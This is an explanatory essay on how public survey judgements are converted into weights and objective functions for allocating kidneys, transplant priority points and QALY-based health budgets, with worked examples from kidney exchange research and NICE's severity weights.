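# Turning public moral judgements into objective functions for allocating scarce medical resources

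## How survey answers become an allocation rule

Health systems have fewer donor kidneys than patients who need them. US surgeons carried out 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit that serves the US transplant system. Hearts and lungs are also scarce, as are ventilators in a bad epidemic. Each shortage calls for an allocation policy, a rule for choosing which patient is offered a scarce resource when it becomes available. Researchers and public bodies have surveyed patients, clinicians and the general public about whom such a rule should favour. They have turned the answers into numbers for use in an objective function, a formula that scores possible allocations or policies and that an algorithm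 tries to maximise.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One is 34, has waited a year and would gain about twenty-five years of life. The other is 61, has waited seven years, would gain eight, and will die sooner without the transplant. A coin toss would give them equal chances. The older patient would get the kidney if it went to whoever had waited longest or was sickest, and the younger patient would get it if the rule were to favour the young or maximise years of life gained. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) reviewed these rules and several more in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, and wrote, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Doctors can estimate how long someone will live after a transplant, but whether that length of time should count is an ethical question. Even using a coin toss involves an ethical judgement, since it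 gives the same chance to a patient who would gain forty years and a patient who would gain four months.

An allocation policy can also contain moral weights that nobody wrote down. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ allocation rules, inferred the weights implicit in its older policy for donor lungs. Distance from the donor hospital outweighed medical urgency and expected survival combined, according to the OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*.

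Designers can use a survey to choose the weights deliberately, partly to avoid imposing their own ethics on everyone else. Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that they still make ethical choices, because somebody has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before any answers come in. In practice, the designers choose which facts about patients are admissible, ask the questions, fit a statistical model to the answers, combine the respondents' views, write the objective function, optimise it, and check what the resulting policy does. Each step involves a choice that the survey answers cannot settle.

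### Which facts, and whose answers

A patient attribute is a fact about a patient that a rule may use, such as age or years waited. An attribute that never appears in a question cannot receive a weight, so the choice of attributes limits the rule before anyone answers the survey. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, described British kidney patients by six attributes: waiting time, tissue match, dependants, age, and two kinds of other illness. They had tried employment in a pilot but dropped it after respondents objected that it discriminated against retired people and people too ill to work. Pilot respondents also gave a high rank to whether the illness was "self-inflicted", but the researchers left this out on medical advice that alcohol and drugs seldom lead to a kidney transplant.

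*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a kidney survey that included both features the earlier survey left out. Participants saw how many hours a week each patient could expect to work after the transplant, and how many drinks a day the patient had before diagnosis. Including or omitting these features is defensible, but only a policy built on the later survey could reward work and sobriety, so respondents' answers only partly determined whether a policy would do so.

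Researchers must also decide whom to survey. Clark and colleagues received responses from 908 patients, 113 healthcare professionals, 48 donors or relatives of donors, and 41 carers. They excluded the general public, who may have no experience of kidney disease. Someone who thinks donated organs belong in some sense to the public would have chosen respondents differently.

### What to ask them

The simplest question is a pairwise comparison, in which people choose which of two options should have priority. They can answer quickly, but their answers don't show how strongly they prefer the option they chose.

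In a discrete choice experiment, respondents make a series of choices between options that vary on several attributes by design, so that an analyst can estimate the weight of each attribute. Clark and colleagues gave each of their six attributes three levels, which makes 729 possible patients and more than a quarter of a million pairs. They used 18 pairs, split into two questionnaires of nine, in which the attributes vary independently of one another. With this design, an analyst can estimate the average weight of an extra year of waiting, but cannot separately estimate whether the year counts for more when the patient has children. The researchers also withheld a "cannot decide" option, because doctors with one kidney to allocate have to choose and uncomfortable respondents might have used the option to avoid choosing. Those are fair reasons, but without the option, a respondent who thinks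 two patients have exactly equal claims is recorded in the same way as one who has a firm view.

In a person trade-off, respondents state how many patients of one kind would be equivalent, in social value, to a given number of another kind. Someone who equates ten patients of kind A with twenty of kind B gives each A twice the weight of each B. Unlike a pairwise comparison, the answer shows how much more weight one kind of patient gets. In *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs*, Nord (1995) reviewed his own studies with the technique and found it appealing in theory but demanding in practice, with enough random error in the answers that it needs fairly large groups.

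### From choices to scores

Suppose the designers have pairwise comparisons. The usual tool for turning them into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score p, so that the chance of people choosing option i over option j is i's share of their two scores:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Only the ratios of the scores matter, since doubling all of them changes no probability. Analysts therefore fix one score at 1.

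*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to a scheme in which patients with incompatible donors swap them, and gives a small example. A hundred people judge each pair among three patients. Of these, 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. If a's score is set at 1, the first result implies a score of 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59, for b, and the second implies 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39, for c. Those scores predict that about 60% of people would choose b over c, but only 58% did. With only two scores free to vary, the model can't match all three results exactly. The best fit is 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predicts shares of 64%, 71% and 59%. Each share is slightly off, but the scores reproduce almost exactly the total number of times people chose each patient (135, 95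 and 70).

The compromise is mild here because the answers are nearly consistent with one another. If majorities had chosen a over b, b over c and c over a, no set of scores could have reproduced the pattern. Anyone who adopts the model decides in advance to treat such a cycle as noise.

Real patients do not come in three kinds, so analysts usually build the score out of attributes. Each attribute x gets a weight w, and the logarithm of a patient's score is the sum of weight times attribute. The log odds of choosing i over j are then the sum of weight times difference:

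log [ P(i over j) / P(j over i) ] = w_1 (x_i1 − x_j1) + w_2 (x_i2 − x_j2) + …

Suppose, with made-up weights, that each year of waiting adds 0.2 to a patient's score and each year of age subtracts 0.03. A 60-year-old who has waited six years is compared with a 40-year-old who has waited two. The older patient gains 0.8 for the four extra years of waiting and loses 0.6 for the twenty extra years of age. The log odds are therefore 0.2, which means a 55% chance that a respondent picks the older patient. Under these weights, one year of waiting offsets about 6.7 years of age. This trade-off is the same for everyone, at every age, because the designer chose a linear model, which may or may not match how respondents think.

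### Combining the respondents

People disagree about these cases, and there are several ways to combine their answers into one rule. Freedman and colleagues pooled everybody's choices and fitted a single set of scores. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with dilemmas for self-driving cars, fitted a model to each person, combined these into a summary model, and used it to work out how the group would vote on a new case. Freedman's later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), estimated how the weights are distributed across the population and drew a fresh set at random whenever a new patient and donor joined the pool, so that minority views would sometimes decide the outcome. These methods may select different patients even when they start from the same kind of answers.

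Pooled weights also depend heavily on who is in the sample. In the British survey, white patients and healthcare professionals clearly gave priority to better tissue matches, while patients from ethnic minorities did not. White patients made up 92% of the patients who answered but about 80% of kidney patients in the country, so a pooled weight on tissue matching would be too high to represent the country's kidney patients. Some respondents may also have a stake in the outcome. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that the preferences participants report may not be their true ethical priorities.

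### From scores to an objective

If the designers use these scores as the weights in an objective function, the allocation can depend on how the scores are scaled. Suppose that, of the three patients above, a hospital can treat either a alone or b and c together. The totals are 1.00 for a and 0.97 for the pair, so an algorithm that maximises the total treats a, and two patients go without. Nobody asked the respondents whether a should count for more than b and c combined, and it is hard to believe that many of them would have said yes. Taking the square root of every score keeps the three patients in the same order but raises the pair's total to about 1.39, while a's stays at 1.00, so the algorithm treats b and c instead. Nothing in the survey favours the raw scores over their square roots as a measure of how much each treatment is worth.

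A Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people choose a patient, not necessarily how much more that patient's treatment is worth. For example, if two patients are alike except that one would gain ten years from a transplant and the other ten years and a month, nearly everyone will pick the second. If 99 people in 100 do, the second patient's score will be 99 times the first's, even though the transplant would give the second patient only one more month.

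The main limitation of the kidney work, according to Noothigattu and colleagues, is that a 0.9 probability of people preferring a young patient to an old one does not imply that the young patient has nine times the societal value. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own results, in which the top kind of patient scored more than four times as high as the next. They used the scores only to choose among matchings that already treat as many patients as possible, so their algorithm never has to choose between one high-scoring patient and two lower-scoring ones. The same problem arises outside medicine. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, a study of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so a model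 fitted to these preferences gives the two improvements the same importance. They also prove that no algorithm using only better-or-worse judgements can always find the option people most prefer when improvements in one place have to be traded against improvements in another.

People waver more between options they find close in value, so where wavering is the main source of disagreement, the choice shares behind the scores carry some information about how much the options differ in value. This inference fails when a difference is small but obvious. It also fails when half the respondents feel strongly one way and half the other, because the model then gives both patients the same score. The scores are reasonably safe to use for ranking patients. Designers who want more than a ranking have to ask respondents for magnitudes, as the person trade-off does, or defend an assumption about them.

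Designers also have to decide whether the objective function adds up points for patients or scores system outcomes, meaning the results of a whole policy over time, such as deaths on the waiting list per year. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) score system outcomes, and argue that asking which patient should come first confuses the means with the ends.

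How much the optimiser has to do depends on that decision. If the points go to patients, a computer may only have to sort a list. If they go to system outcomes, it has to search for a policy whose long-run results score well. The result is a learned policy, meaning one that an algorithm found by training or optimisation. The algorithm searches only the kinds of policy that the designers allow, under any constraints they add.

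The last step is to check the rule, usually by simulation. The weight on waiting time isn't enough to predict how many people will die while they wait, because that also depends on who falls ill and which organs become available. The OPTN simulated its proposed lung weights to confirm the expected outcomes and look for unintended ones. Such simulations can reveal harms only in the outcomes someone chose to measure.

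### Where the positions part

Researchers who accept this approach disagree about what public judgements should apply to. Some use public choices between patients to score the patients directly. Health economists more often weight the health gain, so that a year of life counts for more when it goes to certain people. The OPTN has asked the transplant community to weigh criteria such as urgency and survival against one another, while Zilberstein and colleagues ask about system outcomes and leave the treatment of individual patients to the optimiser. Others reject the approach altogether, either because popular answers can be unjust or because, as Baum argues, society has no single aggregate view to find. Researchers can test much of what is in dispute. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same kidney dilemmas to the same people more than once to see whether they would repeat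 their answers. Other questions are whether answers about kidneys hold for ventilators or in another country, and whether people weigh patients up in anything like the way a weighted score does. If they do, researchers still need to work out how to combine the answers of people who disagree, and how wrong the weights can be before the policy leaves patients meaningfully worse off.

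## Scoring patients from public choices between them

The most direct way to use the public's choices between patients is to base each patient's priority on those choices. Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchange, where computers already decide who is offered a transplant. They developed the whole method, from survey questions to a working algorithm, and described it in a 2018 conference paper and a fuller 2020 journal version.

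### How a kidney exchange finds its matches

Many patients with kidney failure have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. If donor A can give to patient B and donor B can give to patient A, both patients get a transplant. Three pairs can also swap, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient and the last donor giving to the first pair's patient. Computer scientists call these swaps cycles. The surgeries in a cycle usually have to happen at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already had a kidney could back out, so exchanges seldom allow cycles of more than three or four pairs. Some exchanges also run chains, which start with a donor who has no particular patient to help. Roth (2026), in *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge*, reproduces US health department figures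 showing that there are fewer than 7,000 living donors a year, a number that has barely changed in two decades.

The possible cycles in a pool overlap, and a donor can give only one kidney, so the exchange needs a set of cycles in which each pair appears at most once. Computer scientists write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers. Each possible cycle c gets a variable x_c, which is 1 if the exchange uses the cycle and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight w_c, which is the sum of the weights of its transplants. The program is:

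maximise the sum of w_c · x_c over all cycles c

subject to: for each pair, the x_c of all the cycles containing it add up to 1 or less

If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solution maximises the number of transplants. Once cycles of three are allowed, no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly, though specialised software can handle real pools. People could not do this by hand, so Freedman and colleagues think the moral priorities must be built into the objective function before the algorithm runs.

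One example has three patient-donor pairs. The first patient has blood type A and a type B donor. The other two patients each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type B patients will not get a transplant. Either swap gives two transplants, and a standard algorithm's choice between them depends on details of the software.

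### The case for asking the public

Kidney exchanges already give some patients priority. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) sets out the US points table that took effect in October 2019. Every match earns 100 points, and the algorithm selects the set of exchanges with the highest total. A match earns another 150 points if the patient once donated an organ, 100 if the patient was under 18 at registration, and up to 2,000 if the patient's antibodies rule out almost every donor. Freedman and colleagues describe such weights as often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee. Since exchanges use weights anyway, basing them on a survey at least lets outsiders check who was asked, what the questions were and how the answers became a score.

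Freedman (2017) also argues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, the undergraduate thesis behind the paper, that people may be more willing to live under a policy they had a say in. Public support matters because an exchange depends on new patients and donors joining, and anyone might need a kidney one day. She would still let policymakers moderate the result so they could exclude characteristics such as race.

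Freedman and colleagues propose a hybrid in which people first name the facts that ought to matter, and their choices then set the weights on those facts only. This is also meant to avoid the problems with two other ways of building morality into machines. Programmers could start from an ethical theory, but ethicists disagree about which theory is right, and most theories are too vague to run on a computer. They could instead train a system only on examples of human judgements, but it might learn patterns that nobody would defend, and it might be unable to give reasons for its decisions.

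The complaint about committees is only partly fair. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, the 2015 report by Woodbury and Stewart that Freedman and colleagues cite, describes how the US committee's advisers reran 136 past rounds of matching under 24 different points schemes. They rejected a guarantee for matches within one hospital because it would have reduced the total number of matches by 4.3%. They gave 75 points to matches where an earlier test had already found donor and patient compatible, to equal the points for a moderately hard-to-match patient. An outsider can follow that reasoning and dispute it. A survey would add most for past donors and children, the entries that look most like moral judgements. The advisers discussed the existing 150 and 100 points for these groups but left them unchanged, and the report doesn't show how either number was derived.

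### What the respondents judged

The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked each person for four facts that a policy for the kidney waiting list "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Participants listed age 80 times as a fact to use and 10 times as one to leave out. The counts were 53 and 5 for health behaviours such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for having dependants. The researchers kept the top three. They accept that using age as an example in the instructions probably raised its count.

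The researchers then gave each fact two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight kinds of patient, and so 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting 8,092 comparisons.

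| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
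| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Half the respondents saw each pair in the opposite order on the screen. This made little difference to the scores, which differed by at most 0.016 when fitted to each half separately.

The ranking is less secure in the middle than it appears in the table. Freedman's thesis gives the raw counts for all 28 pairs. When respondents chose between the 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, 151 picked the younger patient and 138 the older. The scores put the older patient ahead and predict that about 66% of people would choose that patient. A vote of 151 to 138 could easily go the other way in a new sample, but it's much too far from 66% for chance to explain the gap. The older patient ranks higher because they did better against each of the other six patients. But whenever a 30-year-old was paired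 with a 70-year-old, a majority chose the 30-year-old, whatever the patients' drinking or health. Majority votes and Bradley-Terry scores therefore rank these two patients in opposite orders, using the same answers.

The survey also described a different situation from the one in which its results are used. Respondents had to imagine that one kidney had become available for two compatible patients on a waiting list, who had joined at the same time and came from the same neighbourhood. In an exchange, each patient also brings a donor whose kidney goes to somebody else. Someone who would favour the young on a waiting list might think that all patients who bring a donor have earned an equal chance, but the survey had no question about this.

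### Using the scores only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues solve the integer program twice. In the first stage every transplant has a weight of 1, and the algorithm records the largest possible number of transplants, Q. In the second stage the weight of each transplant is the survey score of the patient who receives it, and the program has an extra constraint:

the total number of transplants in the chosen cycles is at least Q

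The scores therefore matter only when solutions treat the same number of people. In another of the paper's examples, a pool of four pairs allows either a cycle of three or a cycle of two, with one pair in both. The algorithm always picks the cycle of three, even if it leaves out the patient respondents liked best.

The researchers stopped there because every survey question set one patient against one other. No respondent had said whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores as if someone had. Freedman suggests in her thesis that a later survey could ask people to compare groups of different sizes, and that the algorithm could then do without the constraint. She also writes that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults, though she cites no survey for this.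 If she is right, the constraint goes against what many people want. The researchers made the moral judgement to put numbers first, which is defensible, without asking the respondents.

To see what tie-breaking would do, they simulated an exchange in which pairs joined and left each day and the algorithm looked for matches in the pool. Each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead, since many real ones fall through. They ran each algorithm 20 times over five simulated years. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the survey scores. The totals could have differed, because the pairs that leave the pool today affect who can be matched tomorrow. But while the standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at about the same rate, the one with survey scores matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring.

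Nearly all of this difference fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, those with a type O patient, a type AB donor or both. A type O patient can accept a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB kidney suits only a type AB patient. The two algorithms matched all other pairs at roughly equal, high rates, because those pairs have so many options that they seldom depend on how a tie is broken. So under the survey scores, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with a type O donor would lose little if the patient's own blood were type A, but could lose a lot if it were type O. A low score therefore does the most harm to patients who already had the worst chances of a match. Freedman and colleagues decline to say whether this counts for or against such a policy.

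Britain's national scheme also uses scores to break ties, though the scores don't come from a public survey. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the transplant service's current policy, ranks five aims in strict order. The first is to maximise two-way exchanges, counting three-way exchanges that contain one. The total number of transplants comes second, and the sum of the patients' match scores comes last. Most of a score usually comes from time in the scheme, at 50 points for each earlier quarterly round. The rest depends on how hard the patient is to match, the tissue match and the donors' ages. A health service can therefore run an exchange with scores in this minor role, and it can have reasons, presumably practical ones here, to put another aim ahead of the number of transplants.

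### When the size of a score matters

Freedman and colleagues worried about the gap between the top two scores, so they tried a different set. They kept the eight kinds of patient in the same order but spaced the scores evenly from 1 down to 0.993. The algorithm matched almost the same proportions of each kind as before, and other scores that kept the order gave similar results. They concluded that these proportions depended almost entirely on the ranking.

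The constraint on numbers probably explains this. When the total is fixed, most of the remaining choices are likely to be between one patient and another, and the patient with the higher score is chosen whether the gap is 0.7 or 0.001. The size of the gap can still matter in principle, for example when the choice is between treating one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked patient or treating two second-ranked patients. The first option has the higher total under the original scores, by 1.003 to 0.473, but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced scores, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must have been too rare in the simulations, or too evenly balanced, to change the overall rates.

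Without the constraint, the two sets of scores would give very different policies. The lower seven scores in the table add up to 0.483, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would choose one top-ranked patient over seven others, one of each remaining kind. It would even choose that patient over 361 patients of the bottom kind. With the evenly spaced scores, it would always choose two patients over one. The finding that only the order matters therefore does not justify using the scores in an algorithm that can accept fewer transplants for a higher total score.

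The figure of 361 is doubtful even as a measure of how people chose. When respondents compared the top and bottom kinds of patient directly, 275 chose the top and 14 the bottom, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The model predicts that only one person in the whole sample would have chosen the bottom. Some of the 14 may have clicked carelessly, and others may have had a reason, such as wanting to help the patient who was worst off. In both cases, the much larger ratio comes from the model and was not something any respondent endorsed.

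The US exchange lets points outweigh the number of matches. A match for a patient whose antibodies rule out almost every donor earns at least 2,100 points, as much as 21 matches that earn only the basic 100. In the reruns of past rounds that Woodbury and Stewart describe, the new scale for such patients lowered the total only from 856 matches to 844, while matches for the hardest-to-match group rose from 22 to 35. The results were almost the same under one alternative that gave that group more than 10,000 points and another that gave it 1,000. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program...* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) found no statistically significant change in match rates over four and a half months after the new table took effect, though with only 141 matches in that time it could hardly have detected a modest one.

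The reruns aren't a good guide to the effects of moral weights. Extra points can't create a compatible donor, as the committee noted, and these patients have so few compatible donors that the algorithm soon runs out of matches to redirect to them. Being 30 or drinking little doesn't restrict a patient's donors in the same way, so large weights on age or drinking would give the algorithm many more chances to choose one transplant over two. The guarantee for matches within one hospital, which reduced the number of matches by 4.3%, is probably a better guide to what a large weight can do when it applies to more of the pool.

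### Who answered, and about what

The survey's respondents were a poor sample of the public. Almost half were between 26 and 35 and almost three-quarters were white, according to Freedman's thesis. Freedman and colleagues call them "very diverse", citing their range of ages, politics and education, but a wide range doesn't make a sample representative. The respondents' strong preference for 30-year-olds over 70-year-olds may partly reflect how young they were.

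The researchers reply that they were testing a procedure and would not use these weights in a real exchange. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons, other hospital staff and policymakers. They don't think doctors should decide alone, since medical training doesn't help much in judging how much a patient's small children should count. This is a fair defence of the study, but the procedure still has no rule for choosing respondents. The researchers expect that priorities would still mainly affect the hard-to-match pairs if the weights came from a better survey. This seems right, because the effect depends more on blood types than on which patients the public favours.

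Having only two values for each fact is a more serious limitation. Many real choices are between patients of, say, 45 and 55, and the survey provides no information about them. A respondent who thinks that each extra year should count slightly against a patient might answer all 28 questions exactly as someone would who thinks that age matters only when one patient is near the start of adult life and the other is near the end. Freedman and colleagues agree that a real exchange would need more values. But five values for each of the three facts would make 7,750 pairs, so the designers would have to ask about a small selection of pairs and assume a formula, as in the British kidney survey.

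The researchers used alcohol to represent behaviour that people generally think a patient can control. But someone who has five drinks a day may be addicted, and respondents could have marked the heavy drinker down for different reasons. Some may have blamed the patient for the illness. Others may have expected the new kidney to fail sooner, and a medical estimate of how long it will last would address that concern better than a question about past drinking. The survey ended by asking people to explain their strategy, but the model uses only their choices, so the score combines blame and prognosis. Freedman and colleagues call drinking "(potentially) controllable" and warn that the result may not extend to other habits, such as drinking soda. They also concede that whoever sets real priorities should first hear from experts how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects.

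They also accept that people disagree with one another and contradict themselves. Freedman's later method of drawing weights at random is meant to deal with disagreement between people. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that short-lived judgements count for less.

Respondents may also agree on something indefensible. Leaving race out of the patient descriptions stops the algorithm from learning a weight on race directly, but the researchers acknowledge that subtler bias could enter through other facts about patients. In her thesis, Freedman writes that "morality is not determined by popular vote" and calls for a separate supervisory system to stop the algorithm from copying people's prejudices. Somebody would have to design that system, and although the committee would no longer choose the points for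 a child or a past donor, it would still have to decide which public preferences to overrule.

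## Weighting health gains by public preference

In the kidney exchange survey, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1.000 whether a transplant would add five years of life or forty. Health economists instead start from the size of the gain, which they measure in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer time at lower quality, so ten years at half of full health make five QALYs. Economists usually aim to produce as many QALYs as possible, and they can then use public preferences to weight each QALY according to who receives it.

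The scarce resource in this work is usually a health budget, and the choice is between treatments for whole groups of patients. The objective function is:

maximise the sum of w_g · Q_g over all groups of patients g

subject to: total spending stays within the budget

Here Q_g is the number of QALYs that group g gains, and w_g is the weight on each of those QALYs. If every weight is 1, the formula maximises total health.

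Suppose a health service has £1 million left, enough to fund one of two treatments. The first would give 40 QALYs to people with a mild illness, and the second would give 30 to people with a severe one. With equal weights, the service funds the first. If each QALY for the severely ill counts 1.7 times, the second treatment scores 51 and the service funds it instead, even though it produces 10 fewer QALYs. If the weight is 1.2, the second scores only 36 and the service still funds the first. The decision changes at a weight of about 1.33, so a survey has to measure how much people care about severity as well as whether they do.

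### How a survey produces a weight

If every patient would gain the same amount of health, the ratio of the two patient numbers in a person trade-off gives the weight almost directly.

For the discrete choice experiment in *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?* (2021), Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues asked 905 members of the UK public to choose, 15 times, which of two health conditions should get a new treatment. The conditions differed in how well doctors understood the cause, how quickly they could diagnose it, the prognosis, how much patients relied on care, and whether other treatments existed. The new treatment would add 0.5, 1, 5 or 10 QALYs per person.

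The researchers estimated a coefficient for each level of each attribute. It was 0.33 if the new treatment would be the only one and −0.24 if patients already had a choice of treatments. The coefficient on health gain rose from −0.06 at one QALY to 0.38 at five, which is 0.11 per QALY. Dividing one difference by the other gives the amount of health that respondents would give up to treat the people who had nothing:

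[0.33 − (−0.24)] / 0.11 ≈ 5.2 QALYs

This is a fixed bonus, so a funding body needs a further assumption to turn it into a multiplier. With a bonus of 5.2 QALYs, one QALY for people without a treatment is worth 6.2 QALYs for people with several, a weight of 6.2. Five QALYs are worth 10.2, a weight of only about 2. The experiment can't show whether a bonus or a multiplier is closer to what people think, because its design did not allow the importance of one attribute to depend on another.

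The bonus also depends on which part of the health scale the analyst uses. Going from half a QALY to one raised the coefficient by 0.64, more than going from one to five did. Going from five to ten raised it by only 0.01. At the bottom of the scale, the preference for people without a treatment would be worth less than half a QALY. Even in the middle of the scale, the 95% confidence interval for the bonus runs from 0.7 to 9.7 QALYs.

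### What people chose

Morrell and colleagues expected people to favour patients with more distressing illnesses. On average, respondents did the opposite, except that they preferred to help people without a treatment. They would choose to treat a condition that kills within two years over a curable one only if the treatment gave 15.6 more QALYs per person, more than any treatment in the survey offered. Some may have thought the prognosis described the result of the new treatment, although they were told in each question that it applied to current treatments. A subgroup consistently favoured the worse conditions, and the model explained only about 10% of the variation in answers. Morrell and colleagues also describe a similar UK experiment by Rowen and colleagues (2016), which found support for extra weight at the end of life but had inconsistent results on weighting by the healthy years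 people lose to illness.

A Dutch experiment also seems to count against severity weights, but it doesn't separate severity from the size of the health gain. In *Value judgment of new medical treatments*, Nicolet, van Asselt and colleagues (2020) showed 1,253 members of the public and 1,389 patients pairs of people who had suddenly fallen ill, and asked which should get a new treatment. Both samples favoured people whose health had been better beforehand. But those people would also live their extra years in better health, so respondents may have been choosing the larger gain. Twenty more years at 90% of full health are 18 QALYs, while twenty at 50% are 10. An unweighted QALY total would favour the same people, which critics see as discrimination against disabled people. The result doesn't show that respondents would value the same gain less if it went to someone in worse health.

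Researchers have also looked for weights based on disadvantage. Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026), in *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions...*, gave 614 Dutch adults 12 choices between treatments or prevention programmes for 10,000 patients. The options varied in total healthy years gained, insurance premiums, and how the gain was split between the richer and poorer halves of the patients. Each half got 50% of the gain, or one half got 75% and the other 25%.

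On average, respondents would give up some total health to keep the gains equal, but not to favour either income group. They would accept a programme that favoured the poorer half only if it produced 14,283 more healthy years in total than the equal split, and one that favoured the richer half only if it produced 64,721 more. The second figure is an extrapolation, since no two options in the survey differed by more than 40,000 years.

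No fixed weights on the two groups can reproduce this preference. If a healthy year counted for more when it went to a poorer patient, the split that gave poorer patients 75% would score highest. If it counted for less, the opposite split would score highest, and if it counted the same, all three splits would tie. To respect these answers, designers would have to add a penalty for the gap between the two groups' gains.

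The penalty could hurt the poorer people it might seem to protect. The researchers estimate that a programme that gives each half 10,000 healthy years is about as good as one that gives the poorer half 25,700 and the richer half 8,600. Respondents saw the split as percentages, and might have chosen differently if they had seen how many years poorer patients would lose to make the split equal. Equal gains would also preserve the existing gap of 21.4 years in good health between the richest and poorest fifths of Dutch people.

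### The severity weights in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service must fund. Its committees start by counting all QALYs equally, but they can give more weight to gains for people with severe conditions. NICE (2026) sets out the current weights in its manual:

| Weight on each QALY | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost |
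|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Fewer than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 or more |

The loss is the difference between what patients can expect under current treatment and what other people of the same age and sex can expect. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies.

*Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024), a guide to these calculations, gives the example of 20-year-olds whose illness halves their quality of life and shortens their lives from 80 years to 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35 QALYs, or 58%. A loss of 35 would earn the top weight, but the example leaves out discounting for simplicity. NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2. A group of 60-year-olds who lost the same share of their future health would get no extra weight,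 because they have fewer years to lose. The rule therefore tends to favour younger patients even though it has no weight for age.

NICE normally considers a medicine good value if it costs less than £25,000 per QALY, and needs stronger reasons to approve it as the cost rises to £35,000 and beyond. Suppose a medicine for severely ill patients costs £40,000 per QALY. With a weight of 1.7, the cost per weighted QALY is about £23,500, so NICE would probably approve it. But if the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, other patients lose 1.6 QALYs for each one the severely ill patients gain. NICE's manual accepts that weighting can reduce total health in this way, and says there is an ethical reason to value severely ill patients' gains more.

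Public preference played only a limited part in setting the weights. From 2009, NICE gave extra weight to treatments that extended the lives of people close to death. When it reviewed its methods, it found little evidence that the public wanted this and better evidence that people valued gains in severe conditions generally, so in 2022 it replaced the old weight with the present ones. NICE used this evidence to help decide what to weight, but set the size of the weights to fit the budget. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) explains that the designers spread the extra weight previously given to end-of-life treatments over severe conditions. Across decisions from 2011 to 2019, the average weight was 1.125 under the old rule and would have been 1.119 under the new one. NICE would have needed the health department's agreement to make the weights more generous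 overall. NICE calls the design pragmatic and says this was acceptable because there was no robust evidence of how much extra the public values treating severe conditions.

A later survey suggests lower cut-offs than NICE's. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, put person trade-offs to 990 people in England and Wales. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* reports that people regarded a condition as severe once it took about 50% of future health. The value of a gain, relative to the same gain for people who lose 20%, rose to about 1.7 at a loss of 65% and then levelled off. When NICE measures severity as a share of health lost, it starts adding weight at 85% and reaches the same maximum weight at 95%. The drug industry's trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), paid for the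 study, and its members would gain from lower cut-offs. The results are still worth considering, but they would be more convincing if someone else repeated them.
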